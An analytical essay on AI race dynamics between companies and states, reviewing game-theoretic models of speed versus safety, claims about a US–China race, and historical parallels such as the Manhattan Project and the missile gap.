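Someone can believe in a short window without wanting to race. Yudkowsky believes the window is short, and he called for a worldwide halt. People who race usually also believe that coming first brings a great advantage, and that they would handle the system better than a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives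 us room to maneuver", meaning that the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe. They object that he assumed both that China would not attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead this way.

Fear of other AI developers has already led people to start new, competing companies in an attempt to make the race safer. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would probably build AI regardless, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace later left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Both companies are now among the leading developers.

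### Planning to act alone

Critch argues that intending a pivotal act is enough to start a race. If a company plans to shut down every other project, its rivals stand to lose any say over the future and any chance to try their own ideas about safety, so they will take greater risks to come first. The rivals are likely to find out about the plan, because employees change jobs and talk. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people.

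Critch also expected trouble inside the company. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they would trust each other less as the company grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. This prediction is plausible, but Critch gave no example of a company where this had happened, and in 2022 he thought the leading companies did not have such plans.

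Wentworth fairly objected that Critch listed these drawbacks without comparing alternatives. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of preparation it would need. Wentworth wants to compare the chances of a unilateral act and a joint one, but each affects the other. A company that frightens its rivals and its government while preparing to act alone makes it harder for them to act together, and may make it impossible.

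In the same discussion, Scott Alexander suggested that well-meaning developers don't need to race each other, because each should be just as happy for another well-meaning developer to come first. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests otherwise, since developers can all mean well and still disagree about whom to trust.

### Talk of a race with China

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They warned that either could increase the risk of conflict or encourage people to neglect safety and governance, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation. They also acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced aim of leading the world in AI.

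Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, went further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The article in Transformer, by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

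This is good evidence about the government's published plans, but the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. A company with less money and fewer chips may still be trying to catch up. A secret state project would not appear in a public plan either, although its data centres would be hard to hide.

American companies and politicians have used the AI race as an argument against regulation. Transformer cites a campaign website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up safeguards for speed a "Regulation Sacrifice". Its examples include President Trump's decision to rescind his predecessor's AI order while promising to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

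Talk of a race in one country can also affect the other. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

So far, however, warnings of a race have been slow to bring one about. American warnings about a Chinese challenge in AI go back to 2017. If Rendall and colleagues are right that in October 2026 China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, nine years of warnings had not provoked the reaction they fear. They observe that even the United States, which loosened its controls on chips for China, has not raced consistently. The warnings may have only a weak effect, or the effect may appear only once leaders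 believe that superintelligence is close.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also show why racing is dangerous. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government.

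They add that a rival may attack if it expects to lose but wait if it thinks it can win. The leader can therefore avoid war most easily when the race is very close, but then it has no spare time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a comfortable lead.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state will hold back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

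That threshold depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If the reward is *r* instead of 2, a state should hold back only if

*p* > 1 / (11 − *r*)

With a reward of 9, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival. Above 10, it should race whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both states would race even without talk of a race. Such talk does the most harm between these extremes, where it can push *p* below the threshold and make both states race when both would have preferred not to.

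In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States' decision depends on what it believes about China. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would have held back if it had put China's chance at 5 per cent.

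The example leaves out China's reaction, which could make a project that looks prudent reckless. If the American project makes China race too, and the United States wins with probability *w*, the total risk is 1 − 0.9*w*. That is below 20 per cent only if *w* is above about 89 per cent.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety as a simple game between teams building AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster.

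When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The leader has to choose a level of safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile. That level is

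*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader half a point ahead runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and one a quarter of a point ahead runs a 75 per cent risk. The leader becomes more reckless as its rival gets closer.

The table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
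|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Each team then has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and with two teams a small cut is too unlikely to change the winner to be worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has more reason to cut safety. Making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, *µ* at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 73 per cent with public knowledge and 82 per cent with private knowledge.

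On this model, monthly reports of how many months each company is behind could encourage the leader to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build, so openness may also reduce enmity. In the model, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

A false belief can be worse than either knowledge or ignorance. In an example that goes slightly beyond the paper, a leader is 0.75 ahead but thinks its lead is only 0.25. With full enmity, it would accept a 75 per cent risk of disaster, although it could have won while accepting only 25 per cent.

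The model covers only part of the mechanism. It treats capabilities as fixed and has no timeline, so nobody can make the first dangerous system arrive sooner by working harder. The teams also choose once and cannot negotiate.

### How far away the prize is

Time is central to the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers need *W* steps to reach a large prize *B*, and earn a smaller benefit *b* in each round on the way. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a small cost. An unsafe one completes *s* steps per round (*s* here means speed), but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

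In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the benefit of each round is 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step and outweighs everything else. If it takes a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01 per step, and the benefit of each round matters more.

When the prize is near, the smaller payments hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize over *W* rounds, so each earns *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Both do better by being safe if

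*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if the risk passes a higher limit,

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between them, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over. When Han and colleagues set the risk at 60 per cent, unsafe developers dominated the short race and safe ones dominated the long race.

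Real developers do not know *W* and have to act on an estimate. If they think the prize is near when it is far away, they may behave as if in the short race and take risks they would otherwise avoid. The effect would be small if the danger were so great that nobody would take those risks, or so slight that they were worth taking however long the race.

Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so finishing early is good in itself, and they measure the common good by what the developers earn. Unsafe development is therefore the better choice in their model when the risk is below 33 per cent, but that conclusion makes no sense if a setback could kill people who never entered the race.

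Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing a version of this race in pairs, with mixed results. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

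The researchers then looked for other patterns. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were 80 to 90 per cent higher when the opponent had just chosen it, which fits the idea that one player's recklessness provokes the other's. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. It was barely significant in one full version of the analysis, not significant in another, and depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, the patterns need to be tested again.

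### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began largely from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so the fear was reasonable. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war. German research continued on a much smaller scale, while the United States kept racing to build a bomb first.

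In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and hardly anyone besides Joseph Rotblat left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Oppenheimer later testified that his laboratory had never worked harder to speed up the project than after that surrender. By then there were other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was not over, the government had spent about $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

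Fear of Germany also helped alert the Soviet Union to Western work on a bomb. American and British physicists stopped publishing work on fission to keep it from German scientists. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence in the journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Spies were sending Moscow much more detailed reports, so the silence probably made only a small difference. Still, the race against Germany gave the Soviet Union a reason to build a bomb and a design to copy.

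The case is evidence that fear can start a race, but weaker evidence that better information can stop one, because the project had acquired other purposes by the time its leaders learned the truth.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans came to believe it was far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence analysts estimated in August 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

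By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead. Kennedy nevertheless expanded the missile programme, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union also began a huge build-up in the 1960s and had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles by about 1970.

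In a speech in September 1967, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the United States had prepared for a possible Soviet build-up, though it had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned one. He said that with more accurate information, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side responded to what the other built.

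This case fits the self-fulfilling mechanism more closely, because belief in a gap that did not exist encouraged an American build-up, which Moscow then answered. But the false estimate was only one cause. The air force wanted far more than 1,000 missiles, and Congress would probably have resisted a much smaller force. Moscow might also have built more missiles even if Washington had shown restraint, especially after its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

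McNamara's conclusion seems to contradict the result that information makes races more dangerous, but the difference is partly due to what the information reveals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader becomes reckless if public knowledge shows that a rival is close, but can be more careful if it shows a comfortable lead. The satellite photographs showed a comfortable lead, while comparisons of today's AI companies mostly show close rivals.

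### When urgency is worth its cost

Even so, people need not keep quiet about a short window if it really is short. Suppose a warning persuades governments to start negotiating a year earlier, but also makes companies speed up and brings the dangerous capability forward by three months. Governments still gain nine months. The warning does harm only if it brings the capability forward by more time than it brings negotiations forward, as it would if companies sped up and no government negotiated.

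Alarm has sometimes helped governments agree, as it did before the 1963 test ban. It can also make developers more willing to slow down, as the replies to Amodei's call for pacing showed. People who hear that the window is short may conclude that they should hurry or that everyone should stop, depending on whether they expect others to stop too.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the view that an American effort to build AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the best way to make American values prevail, "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction". This could be true if the rival is determined to race anyway, because holding back would then gain nothing. But the essay warns that a bet can look profitable in isolation but lose once the rival responds. A government would therefore need to know how much of the rival's effort is a response to its own.

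The advantage may also be harder to keep than the word "race" suggests. According to a critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, competition in AI has no finish line and others quickly copy what the leader learns. If so, winning gives the racers less time than they expect, though fear of losing can still make them take risks.

### Fear or profit

Racing might also have little to do with anyone's belief about the window. An AI company that releases a better model first wins customers, staff and investment even if nobody there expects superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as development driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI before others. Outsiders may be unable to tell that motive from a desire to sell more subscriptions.

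Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests that commerce drives the race, which the title of one of his essays places inside the United States: *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. If he is right, a more accurate view of China would remove a popular argument against regulation but would not stop the companies from competing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports something similar from war games, in which people playing AI companies generally behaved less responsibly than those playing the American or Chinese government. However, players who were behind often started a conflict near the end, which looks more like fear than greed. War game results can also reflect what the players expect more than what companies and governments would do.

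Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition the same for everyone, so they could not measure its effect. A new experiment could separate the two motives by paying all players the same for speed, but giving some no rival and telling the others, at random, that their rival was close or far behind. If players with no rival took just as many risks, the payment would explain their behaviour. If players took more risks only when they thought a rival was close, their belief about the rival would matter.

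Outside the laboratory, researchers could look for events that changed beliefs much more than profits. One candidate is METR's November 2026 report on faster progress at Anthropic, which made forecasters expect automated research sooner but did not present any company with a new rival product. If other developers shortened their safety tests soon afterwards, and no new release explained it, that would suggest the change in belief was the cause. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is a poor test because it both alarmed people about China and gave American companies a cheap competitor.

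Companies' private conduct is another clue to their motives. A company that mainly wants revenue should hurry to sell its best model, while one that fears losing a decisive race has more reason to keep the model for its own research. Minutes and emails written when such decisions were made would be better evidence than public essays, because executives who want subsidies or lighter regulation have an incentive to talk about China whatever they believe.

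The American rule on remote access to chips may soon make it possible to test the claim that American AI companies are hurrying because they fear China. If Chinese developers fall from three months behind to nine, companies that were hurrying for that reason could spend more time on safety. If the American companies keep the same pace, the more likely causes are competition with each other or the money to be made. Telling those two apart would require a limit that applied to all the American companies at once, so that none would fall behind the others by slowing down.
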